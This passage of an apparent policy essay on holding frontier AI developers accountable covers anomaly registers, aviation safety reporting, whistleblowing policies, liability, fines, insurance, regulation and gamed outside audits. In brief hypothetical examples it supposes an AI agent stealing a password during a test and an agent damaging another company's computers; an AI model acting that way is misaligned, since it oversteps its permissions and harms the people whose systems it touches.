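| 3 | 40,000 | 14 | 3.5 | 4 | The test environment contained every event |
| 4 | 50,000 | 24 | 4.8 | 5 | The rate is in line with earlier versions |

Someone who reads only one release report sees a model that met its limit. The register lists the original limit beside every result, so the register's owner can see that the developer has exceeded that limit since version 2 and that the rate has more than tripled.

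The testers may have been honest throughout. At the original limit, 20,000 tasks would produce four events on average, and chance alone would produce five or more about 37 percent of the time. The result for version 2 is weak evidence of a problem, and the owner might reasonably allow the release while asking for more tests. But if the developer then raises the limit to 3, version 3 will be judged by a looser standard. By version 4 the original limit would allow ten events, and the testers have found 24. If the true rate were still at that limit and the events were independent, chance would produce 24 or more only about once in 8,000 trials.

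A rising rate could also mean that the tests have become harder. The owner can check this by having the testers run the same tasks on every version, alongside any new ones. Without this comparison, the developer could mistake harder tests for a decline in safety, or dismiss a real decline as a change in the tests.

### How aviation shares its warnings

A company's own register doesn't warn its competitors. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer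 Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by funding the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began work in April 1976. The FAA asked NASA to run it because NASA does not enforce aviation rules. Anyone may report a safety problem, but most reports come from aviation workers such as pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics. NASA keeps their identities confidential, and the FAA gives them some protection from penalties.

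A specialist reads each report and removes anything that could identify the person who sent it. If the report points to a hazard that needs correcting, ASRS sends an alert to an organisation with the authority to act. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and prints excerpts in a monthly newsletter.

ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one alert for every 250 reports. Most of its work is therefore sorting and studying reports that do not lead to an alert.

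NASA says ASRS contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and that the collision-avoidance equipment now used on aircraft originated in ASRS. These examples are useful, but they come from the agency that runs the system, and NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". The case for ASRS is persuasive mainly because the TWA crew lacked a specific warning that another crew could have given them.

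The reports are less useful for measuring how often something goes wrong. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* explains that the agency does not verify them, and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. When reports to an Air Charter Safety Foundation programme fell in 2025 (AIN, 2025), the foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but cautioned that fewer employees might simply be taking part. A developer that relied on voluntary reports could likewise mistake a lack of reports for safety.

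Some writers want to adapt the aviation model to AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI systems in use, draws on a proposal by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis to separate incident reporting from liability and create independent bodies to investigate incidents. These bodies matter because, once a confidential report is filed, someone still has to obtain the records and find out what happened.

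### Stone's proposals for opening up a company

Warnings can also get lost on their way up a single organisation. Early in 1985 the booster project prepared an 18-page briefing on O-ring damage, which noted that low temperature had made leaks more likely. For the top-level review, the project cut it to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature.

Vaughan takes from Christopher Stone the remedy of a court settlement that would "mend the information net" inside a company. The settlement could set standards for handling information and require a detailed internal reporting system. For an AI developer, it might require an anomaly register and specify who must see each entry. It could also require staff to attach the original test results to any summary they send upwards, so that senior readers could check what the summary left out.

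Such a register would need to hold more than test scores. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping records of how users and agents behaved, how permissions changed, which safeguards were in place and who approved each decision. With those records, an investigator could find out whether a failure began in the model or with a decision to relax a safeguard. But detailed logs can expose users' private conversations, even after the developer has removed their names.

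One of Stone's government inspectors could compare the register with the underlying logs and question the person who had reclassified an anomaly. A public director on the company's board could receive reports of breached limits without waiting for the chief executive to pass them on. Without the inspector, the director would be less useful, because board members have little time and would depend on the kind of summaries that had failed NASA's senior officials.

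A court can impose a settlement only once a company is before it, so a regulator that wanted to prevent a dangerous release would have to require the same records in advance.

### People who still have doubts

Stone's remaining proposal was to help and protect whistleblowers, who take warnings past the managers who would normally decide what to do with them. At Thiokol, Boisjoly told the vice president of engineering in July 1985 that the company risked losing a flight unless it acted immediately. In October Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol engineer, began a report with "HELP!" and complained that others were delaying the team working on the O-rings "by every possible means". He came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem, but when the commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

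A confidential line to someone outside the project might have helped Ebeling, but it would not have guaranteed action. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the erosion in August 1985, and the commission thought it serious enough to require repairs before the next flight. Yet the briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying. According to Vaughan, the engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had also continued to endorse flights in formal reviews. Anyone who heard their doubts privately would have had to weigh them against the engineers' official recommendations.

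Whistleblowers have good reason to hesitate. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases, and fear of retaliation had discouraged more than 40 percent of the whistleblowers. Half first reported to someone outside the organisation, and more than 80 percent had gone outside by their final report. This fits a pattern in which people try internal channels and go elsewhere when those fail.

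The sample is small, and Beri and Baker drew it from lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, so we can learn little from it about people who stayed silent or were ignored. Nearly all the whistleblowers also understood the general nature of the wrongdoing, whereas staff who have normalised a danger may see nothing to report. Beri and Baker recommend paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps 10 to 30 percent, as US financial regulators do. That gives people a reason to expose a violation, but an engineer worried about a risk that broke no rule would have received nothing.

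OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report a safety concern anonymously even if nobody has broken a rule. The compliance team consults experts and can refer the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. This scope is right for catching normalization, but the review itself is narrower. It aims to establish whether "the right decision makers" acted on sufficient information, and OpenAI does not treat it as a formal investigation. NASA had the right people on the telephone before the Challenger launch, but a reviewer would have had to look for the missing temperature chart to discover that their information was inadequate.

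The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who report problems at AI companies, considered OpenAI's policy on raising concerns the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published. But AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found no route of appeal, no clear guarantee that the compliance team was independent, and no commitment to report on how well the system worked. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

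Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers breaches of the company's own safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it is less suited to reporting a danger that those rules allow. Reports go to the executive responsible for the rules, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. According to AIWI, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to commit publicly to monitoring its whistleblowing system. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies and gave each one zero for independent certification of its system and zero for training staff to use it.

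Employees also have reason to doubt the companies' intentions. Until 2024, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it if they wanted to keep their vested shares. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

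### What counts as a near miss for a model

A pilot who narrowly avoids a mountain knows it was a near miss, but it is harder to say how close a model came to causing harm. If a filter blocks instructions a model has written for making a weapon, the developer could call that a near miss or a safeguard working as intended. If an agent steals a password during a test, nobody is in danger, but the same behaviour might do damage after release.

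Researchers have not settled the question. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covers only harm that occurred. They found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of AI governance, includes a question on whether official reporting covers "near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks". That wording is broad enough to include the stolen password, but it leaves developers to decide what a precursor is.

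A register of anomalies avoids some of this difficulty because staff only have to compare an event with a prediction, not judge how close it came to disaster. If the developer predicted that its filter would stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and it stops 95 percent, that is an anomaly whether or not anyone was harmed. But the method depends on precise predictions, because staff cannot measure results against a promise of "robust safeguards".

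Incidents are also hard to count. One flaw may cause the same failure in thousands of copies of a model, and Sidhu and colleagues ask whether that is one incident or many. The register should record both the flaw, so that engineers know what to repair, and the number of times it occurs, which shows whether the problem is growing.

The number of reports could easily become unmanageable. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day and its monitors flagged one in 10,000, staff would receive 10,000 alerts a day, about as many as the reports ASRS receives in a month. Software can sort the alerts, but someone has to decide how sensitive it should be. An overworked team may turn the sensitivity down whenever the queue grows, which loosens the standard just as raising a release threshold does. Changes to those settings should therefore need the same outside approval as a decision to reclassify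 an anomaly.

Automatic monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Staff who have come to see a failure as normal are unlikely to report it, but it may still alarm customers. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting users' reports about a particular AI system and looking for patterns, much as health authorities do with suspected side effects of vaccines. It found no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A regulator with access to such reports could compare them with the developer's register and look for failures that staff had stopped recording.

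## How liability, fines and enforceable rules change a calculated decision

Anomaly registers and whistleblowers can alert a developer's leaders to a danger, but leaders who are amoral calculators already know about it. Whether a penalty changes their decision depends on its size and on how likely they are to pay it.

### When a fine is large enough to deter

In his economic analysis *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. In Becker's view, offenders have much the same motives as other people but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

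The amoral calculator's condition, G > pF, is a simple case of this idea. In Becker's model, an offence is worth pU(G − F) + (1 − p)U(G) to the offender, where U measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a company that cares only about average profit, this is G − pF, the gain minus the expected penalty. For a frontier developer, G is the extra profit from releasing a model now instead of waiting until it is safer.

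If an early release is worth $200 million, a $1 million fine will not deter it, because a developer certain to pay would still keep $199 million. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $900 million. That fine would deter the release only if the chance of paying it were above about 22 percent, the point at which the expected fine equals the value of the release. At 25 percent, the expected fine is $225 million and the developer waits, while at 20 percent it is $180 million and the developer releases the model.

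The value of p depends on how often violations are noticed and proved. Braithwaite and Geis compare corporate crime with street crime in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*. The owner of a stolen car soon misses it, but the police may never find the thief. When a company breaks a safety rule, its victims may not notice, but anyone who does can usually name the culprit. The regulator then has to prove guilt against a company with good lawyers and complicated records. If someone notices half of all violations and the regulator proves half of those, p is 25 percent and the $900 million fine is large enough to deter the company. If the regulator proves only 40 percent of those noticed, p falls to 20 percent and the fine is too small.

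A regulator that waits for complaints will probably do much worse. Braithwaite and Geis cite a study of British factory inspectors, who learned of only 5 percent of violations from other people's reports and discovered the rest themselves.

Delay weakens a fine too. If appeals last five years and the developer discounts future money at 10 percent a year, a $900 million fine is equivalent to one of about $559 million on the day of the release. The chance of punishment would then have to reach about 36 percent to deter the release.

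In theory, a government could make up for poor detection with enormous fines. A 1 percent chance of paying $25 billion has the same expected cost as a 25 percent chance of paying $1 billion, and catching fewer offenders costs the government less. Becker acknowledges this but notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. He also cites data on seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction generally affected offending more than the severity of the punishment did. Business managers may respond differently. Vaughan cites research in which managers paid most attention to the size of the possible loss and took fewer risks when more was at stake. This supports large corporate fines, although a company cannot pay a fine that exceeds its resources.

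### Paying for harm

A regulator can fine a developer for breaking a rule even if nobody was hurt, whereas liability applies only after an accident. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays if it took less care than the court considers adequate, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) notes that negligence is the usual rule and that courts mainly reserve strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

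Shavell compares the rules by adding the cost of care to the expected harm. Society wants to minimize this sum, x + r(x)h, where x is spending on care, r(x) is the chance of an accident given that spending, and h is the harm if an accident happens. Suppose a release could cause an accident that does $1 billion in harm, and the developer can choose among three levels of testing.

| Spending on testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
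|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $100 million | $100 million |
| $20 million | 4% | $40 million | $60 million |
| $60 million | 2% | $20 million | $80 million |

The middle option costs society least. A developer under strict liability bears the total cost, so it chooses that option. A developer under negligence also chooses it if the court sets the standard at $20 million, because spending that much frees it from liability and spending nothing leaves it with an expected bill of $100 million.

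Negligence and strict liability can lead to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. Under negligence, the careful developer pays $20 million for testing and the victims bear the remaining $40 million of expected harm. The developer would therefore release a model worth only $50 million, even though the total cost is $60 million. Under strict liability it would not, because it would bear the total cost itself. The difference grows with the harm that remains after reasonable care, which may be large for frontier AI because nobody yet knows how to make these models reliably safe.

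In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil makes a similar argument for treating frontier AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, the legal category that already covers blasting with dynamite. The owner of a pet tiger has to pay if it bites off a neighbour's hand, even after taking reasonable precautions.

Courts also have less to determine under strict liability. Under negligence, a court has to work out how much care was appropriate and how much the developer took, and it cannot set a standard for care it cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For a developer, an example might be how hard the testers looked for failures that nobody had described before. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to look for those failures even if no court could ever tell whether it had.

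Both rules depend on proof that the developer caused the harm. Courts traditionally require a probability above 50 percent. If a criminal had access to three companies' models and investigators cannot tell which one helped, each company has a one-in-three chance of being responsible and none pays. A developer that expects this has no reason to reduce the risk. Some courts have instead divided damages according to each company's probable responsibility, so each of the three would pay a third. Shavell shows that this can restore the right incentive if the court calculates the probabilities correctly. If the court uses market shares instead, a developer with an unusually safe model will pay too much.

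Some of this pressure would exist without lawsuits, because customers pay less for a product they know to be risky. Liability matters more when the victims aren't customers. A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack, for example, may never have bought the model, in which case the developer has no sale to lose.

Courts also make mistakes, and a company that fears an unfair finding of negligence may spend too much on precautions. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful activity and innovation. It suggests that a government could reduce this effect by setting safety standards in advance and lowering or removing penalties for companies that meet them.

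### Why damages sometimes need to exceed the harm

Ordinary damages equal the harm, so they deter too little when companies often escape paying. Suppose a practice will cause $100 million of harm and the company could prevent the harm for $60 million. If the company has a one-in-four chance of being held liable, it expects to pay $25 million and continues the practice.

Shavell's answer is to set damages at the harm divided by the chance of liability. Here, $100 million divided by 0.25 gives $400 million, of which the $300 million above the harm is punitive damages. The expected payment is then $100 million, so the company takes the precaution. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) defend the same principle in *Punitive Damages*. Under this rule, a company that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but a company that causes harm in plain view should not, however large the harm.

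The formula uses a fixed chance of liability, but a larger award can change that chance. Victims have more reason to sue, which raises it, but the company also has more reason to destroy evidence or avoid creating it. If concealment cuts the chance from 25 percent to 10 percent, the $400 million award is again too small, because the expected payment is only $40 million.

### Harm the developer cannot pay for

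All these calculations assume that the developer can pay. A developer that cannot pay the full damages is judgment-proof, and damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it.

Suppose a release has a 0.1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a $500 million precaution that removes the risk is worth buying. But a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it considers only money, it will decline the precaution. A court cannot change this by awarding $2 trillion, because the developer cannot pay more than it has.

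Negligence can work better than strict liability in these conditions. A cheaper precaution might cost $70 million and halve the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the developer would decline it because it reduces expected loss by only $50 million. If courts treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, a developer that buys it escapes liability and avoids the full $100 million expected loss. The developer will still not spend $500 million under a negligence rule, because that exceeds the loss it would avoid.

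Shavell discusses several ways around the problem. The law can make another party pay if that party has more money and some control over the risk, such as a parent company or lender. For AI, that party might be a cloud company that rents computers to the developer. The law can also require a company to hold minimum assets before it begins a dangerous activity, although this shuts out some small companies whose work would be worth the risk.

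The threat of prison can also deter people who would risk only their company's money. Senior executives in the electrical equipment price-fixing case went to prison in 1961. But prosecutors have to meet a high standard of proof. Braithwaite and Geis describe a case in which 51 workers died when scaffolding on a water tower collapsed. The employer had clearly violated US safety regulations, but prosecutors would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violations were wilful and had caused the deaths. That could be even harder to prove if the accident involved a model whose behaviour its own developer could not explain.

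A government could also tax the expected harm. The developer in the example could afford a $1 billion tax, and it would buy the $500 million precaution if that reduced the tax to zero. But officials would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If they put it at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the tax would be $100 million, and the developer would pay it instead of buying the precaution.

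### Compulsory insurance

A judgment-proof company has little reason to buy full insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who considers buying $100,000 of liability cover. Of that cover, $90,000 would pay for victims' losses that the buyer would never have to pay. A law requiring the cover would make the buyer pay for that risk through the premium.

For a developer, the benefit depends on the amount of cover. If the law required $300 billion, an insurer that estimated the risk correctly would charge at least $300 million. The developer could still lose its own $100 billion in a larger disaster, which adds $100 million to its expected costs. The total of $400 million is closer to the $500 million price of the precaution but still below it. Cover of more than $400 billion would make the precaution worth buying, provided the insurer removed the premium for a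 developer that took it. Few insurers, if any, could pay a claim that large, and those that couldn't would be judgment-proof too.

Insurers also need to know what precautions the developer takes, so that they can charge less for safer conduct. Otherwise, the developer pays the same premium whether it is careful or reckless, and the insurance protects it from the consequences. Shavell points out that compulsory insurance would then reduce care, and that a ban on liability insurance might even work better. An insurer of frontier AI would therefore need much of the access that an auditor has. The premium could also help when the developer underestimates the danger, because it depends on the insurer's estimate.

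### Weil's proposal to charge for catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, says he thinks most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages for that risk in smaller cases, where the developer can still pay.

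In the earlier example, the developer could not pay $900 billion of the $1 trillion in harm, which leaves an expected shortfall of $900 million. Suppose the same weakness has a 10 percent chance of first causing a smaller accident, in which an AI agent does $100 million of damage to another company's computers. To recover the $900 million on average, a court would divide it by 0.1 and add $9 billion in punitive damages to that case. The developer would then expect to pay $900 million in punitive damages, $10 million in compensation for the smaller accident and the $100 million it already stood to lose in a disaster. The total, $1.01 billion, equals the expected harm from both accidents. A $500 million precaution that prevents both would now cost the developer less than the liability it could expect without it.

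*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's announcement of a February talk by Weil, describes a wider plan. It combines these punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

A developer might prevent the small accident without reducing the larger risk. It might spend $50 million on a patch that stops agents from damaging other companies' computers but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The patch would save it about $910 million in expected damages. The public would still face the risk of catastrophe, without the warning that the small accident would have given.

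Weil acknowledges this danger and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In the example, if the cheap patch is the obvious remedy for the smaller accident, the court should add little or nothing in punitive damages. The principle is right because it stops the law from rewarding the patch. But to apply it, a court would need expert witnesses who could say which repairs would also help prevent a far more dangerous failure, and AI researchers often disagree about that.

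The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If experts put it at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the punitive award falls from $9 billion to $900 million. An article published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, criticizes the economic theory of punitive damages in general for requiring jurors to estimate probabilities "that cannot be pinpointed".

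American courts might not allow the award anyway. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as unconstitutional. It set no fixed cap, but one of its three guideposts is the ratio of punitive damages to harm, which is 90 to 1 in the example. Weil could reply that the award reflects the risk the developer imposed on everyone else, but judges would have to accept a much broader definition of the relevant harm.

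The proposal also depends on how often a smaller accident comes before a catastrophe. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1 percent instead of 10 percent, the punitive award would have to be $90 billion, nearly the whole value of the company. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, there is no earlier case in which a court could award punitive damages.

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that lawmakers would adopt the plan. That may be true, but people who take the risk seriously still face the problems of measurement and timing.

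In an article for Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described liability as mostly a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that liability deals directly with the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. Weil is right about the problem. Liability is a good remedy for harms that a developer can afford to compensate and a court can trace, but for the catastrophes that worry Weil most, it works only through a chain of estimates that no court has yet attempted.

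### Rules that apply before harm occurs

A regulator with a licensing system can act before an accident happens. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four conditions that determine whether rules that apply in advance work better than liability: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much the system costs to run.

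Developers usually know more about their own models than regulators do, which is a reason to prefer liability. Liability lets the developer choose its precautions, whereas a poorly informed regulator may require the wrong test or forbid something useful. If the regulator had inspectors inside the company, the gap in knowledge would narrow but probably not close.

Rules have an advantage over liability when a developer could not pay the damages it might owe. A developer that would ignore the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment it could not pay may still obey an order to install a $500 million safeguard if it cannot operate without one. Rules also have an advantage where lawsuits are unlikely, because officials can act without waiting for victims to sue. Victims may not realise that a model played any part in what happened to them, or they may each have lost too little to justify hiring a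 lawyer.

Liability is usually cheaper to enforce than regulation. Shavell, in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, explains that regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts examine how careful a company was only after harm occurs. This advantage matters when there are millions of drivers to check, but much less for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers and inspecting them all would cost very little compared with the harm in question.

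For catastrophic risk, ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit outweigh the other considerations. Shavell similarly thinks the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. For smaller harms that victims can trace to a solvent developer, the considerations favor liability. Most developers could cause harms of both kinds. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, Shavell (1984) finds that using both remedies together is generally better, because regulators lack perfect information and companies sometimes are not sued or cannot pay.

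Rules enforced in advance also change the deterrence calculation. A developer that must obtain a licence before a public release cannot easily hide an unlicensed release, so p is close to 1. It could much more easily hide its internal use of an unlicensed model, so the regulator would still need inspections to detect that.

A stop order reduces G. Suppose the early release earns its $200 million evenly over 100 days, and the regulator has a 20 percent chance of proving a violation. If the regulator can only impose the $900 million fine, the expected fine is $180 million and the developer releases early. If it can also withdraw the model after 10 days, a developer that is caught keeps only $20 million. The expected gain falls to $164 million, which is less than the expected fine, so the developer waits. But the order has to come quickly. If it took 60 days, the expected gain would be $184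 million and the developer would release early.

### How companies have responded to penalties

The evidence for this theory from real companies is mixed. Vaughan reviews several studies with weak or negative results. Sally Simpson and Christopher Koper found only weak evidence that punishing companies deterred them from offending again. David Weisburd and colleagues followed white-collar offenders for 126 months and found that those who had been to prison were no less likely to reoffend. Some research suggests that a punitive approach can reduce compliance.

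The results for price fixing and fraud vary. *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing* (Smith, Simpson and Huang, 2007) describes a study of white-bread makers in which stronger enforcement and heavier penalties reduced price fixing, both among the punished companies and among others. Home-repair fraud in Seattle fell after the authorities increased punishments and publicised them, but an experiment on car-repair fraud found no effect from publicity or other interventions.

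Smith and colleagues also surveyed American managers about their own willingness to break the law. The threat of legal action affected it only indirectly, by influencing whether managers considered the conduct wrong and what other consequences they expected, such as losing the respect of family and friends. Managers were also more willing to break the law if a supervisor ordered them to.

Vaughan distrusts this kind of survey because the researchers usually tell managers that an act is illegal and spell out its costs and benefits, which seldom happens at work. This criticism makes the weak results more troubling for deterrence, because managers who respond little to a penalty when someone points it out may respond even less when they have to notice it themselves. But an answer about an imaginary case has no consequences for the manager, who may think more carefully when facing a real fine.

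Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, made the broadest attempt to combine the evidence. They found 265 eligible studies and grouped them by type of intervention, by whether they measured individuals, companies or regions, and by whether they followed them over time. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

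The table gives the main results for companies from studies that compared companies at one point in time. A positive number means less offending. Correlations range from −1 to 1, while differences are gaps between two groups, measured in standard deviations, so the two measures are not directly comparable.

| Intervention | Results averaged | Measure | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
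| Laws | 5 | Difference | 0.02 | Just below 0 to 0.04 |
| Punitive sanctions | 10 | Correlation | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Punitive sanctions | 5 | Difference | 0.20 | −1.10 to 1.50 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 8 | Difference | 0.87 | 0.44 to 1.30 |
| Regulatory policy, including inspections | 18 | Correlation | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.06 |
| Several types combined | 6 | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

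Punishment alone has no clear effect here. Regulatory policy shows a large benefit on one measure and none on the other. The combined approach does better, but its effect is small. Simpson and colleagues also found that weaker research designs tended to produce stronger signs of deterrence, so there is reason to doubt some of the positive results.

Two years later, much the same team published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effects from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only type of intervention that had a significant effect on companies by itself, and its effect varied between measures. Combinations of interventions worked consistently for both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, alongside other measures. *In Search of Donald Campbell*,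 a commentary on the analysis, finds these conclusions credible within the limits of the data and considers inspections particularly important.

Those limits are considerable because "corporate crime" covers offenses from late paperwork to deadly working conditions, and a fine that deters one may not deter the other. Members of the team later used their own data to show this problem. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) warn against combining studies of such a loosely defined subject.

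Becker's theory can also explain the weak results for punishment. A company that calculates will ignore any penalty below the break-even point, so a study of small fines should find no effect. Simpson and colleagues note that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Smith and colleagues cite research on tax evasion in which fear of prosecution had no effect in a simple test but a large effect in one that allowed for a threshold. We therefore know that typical past penalties have worked poorly, but we know much less about fines of several percent of turnover, so supporters of large fines for AI developers are relying mainly on the theory.

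The best evidence for inspections comes from California, where the workplace safety regulator randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the comparison group, injuries fell by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and their cost fell by 26 percent. Levine and colleagues found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or a company's chance of survival.

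The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims instead of the companies' own logs. Inspectors often make companies keep better logs, so an inspection can seem to increase injuries because staff start recording more of them. A regulator that judged AI inspections by developers' incident reports would have the same problem.

The study is not a true randomised trial. The Department of Labor explains, in a review with the same title, that the researchers lacked the original list from which the regulator drew its sample, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected businesses they visited. The department rated the evidence as moderate, although the two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections.

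Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The businesses had an average of 34 employees and each operated at a single site, so they had little in common with a frontier developer. The study also measured outcomes only at places that inspectors chose to visit, so it could not show whether the threat of a visit made other businesses safer, which is the effect that deterrence theory predicts.

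It also does not explain why the inspected workplaces improved. Some employers may have feared a penalty, but Levine notes that an inspector may also have told them something they did not know or reminded them of hazards they had stopped thinking about.

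## How a developer that hides risk defeats outside review

California's regulator decided which workplaces to inspect, but frontier developers mostly decide whether to admit a reviewer, whom to admit, and on what terms. A developer that knows of a danger and plans to release the model anyway can use those choices to get a favourable report.

### Moves against a reviewer

Suppose a developer's leaders know that a model could help criminals carry out serious cyberattacks, and that an honest report would delay a release worth $200 million. They can defeat an outside review without bribing anyone, because each move in the table removes something the review needs to work.

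| Move | What the review loses | What would counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and pay a lenient reviewer | Independence | An outside body assigns the reviewer and pays from a common fund |
| Narrow the scope | Any view of dangers outside the agreed subject | The reviewer sets the scope, can widen it, and publishes what it left out |
| Shorten the time | The chance to run its own tests and follow up surprises | The law sets a minimum period, and the release waits for the report |
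| Withhold records | The raw evidence | The reviewer can demand documents and question staff, and the law punishes omissions |
| Prepare the tested version | Any assurance that the findings apply to the product people use | The reviewer checks the version in actual use, without notice |
| Publish a favourable summary | The warning to people outside the company | The reviewer sends the full report to a regulator and publishes its own summary |

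Honest companies do many of these things too. A developer may hire an assessor it already knows because few others are qualified, or allow only two weeks for the review because its own staff finished late. A single restriction is therefore weak evidence of motive. The countermeasures also depend on one another. A developer that cannot choose its reviewer may still control which records the reviewer sees. Even with full access, a reviewer cannot warn anyone if the company writes the only public account.

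### Auditors paid by the plants they audit

The best evidence on choosing and paying reviewers comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. In 1996 its High Court began requiring plants with a high potential to pollute to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. An audit firm may audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and can lose its certification for a false report. A plant that submits no audit risks closure.

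In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to randomly place about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant under the new rules and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings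 matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93 percent of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41 percent were. The auditors had reported 73 percent of readings as just below the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors overstated the share of readings that complied by 29 percentage points.

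Under the new rules, that gap fell by roughly 80 percent, to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the plant was not paying them. The same people became more honest when their incentives changed, so certifying better auditors would probably have achieved less.

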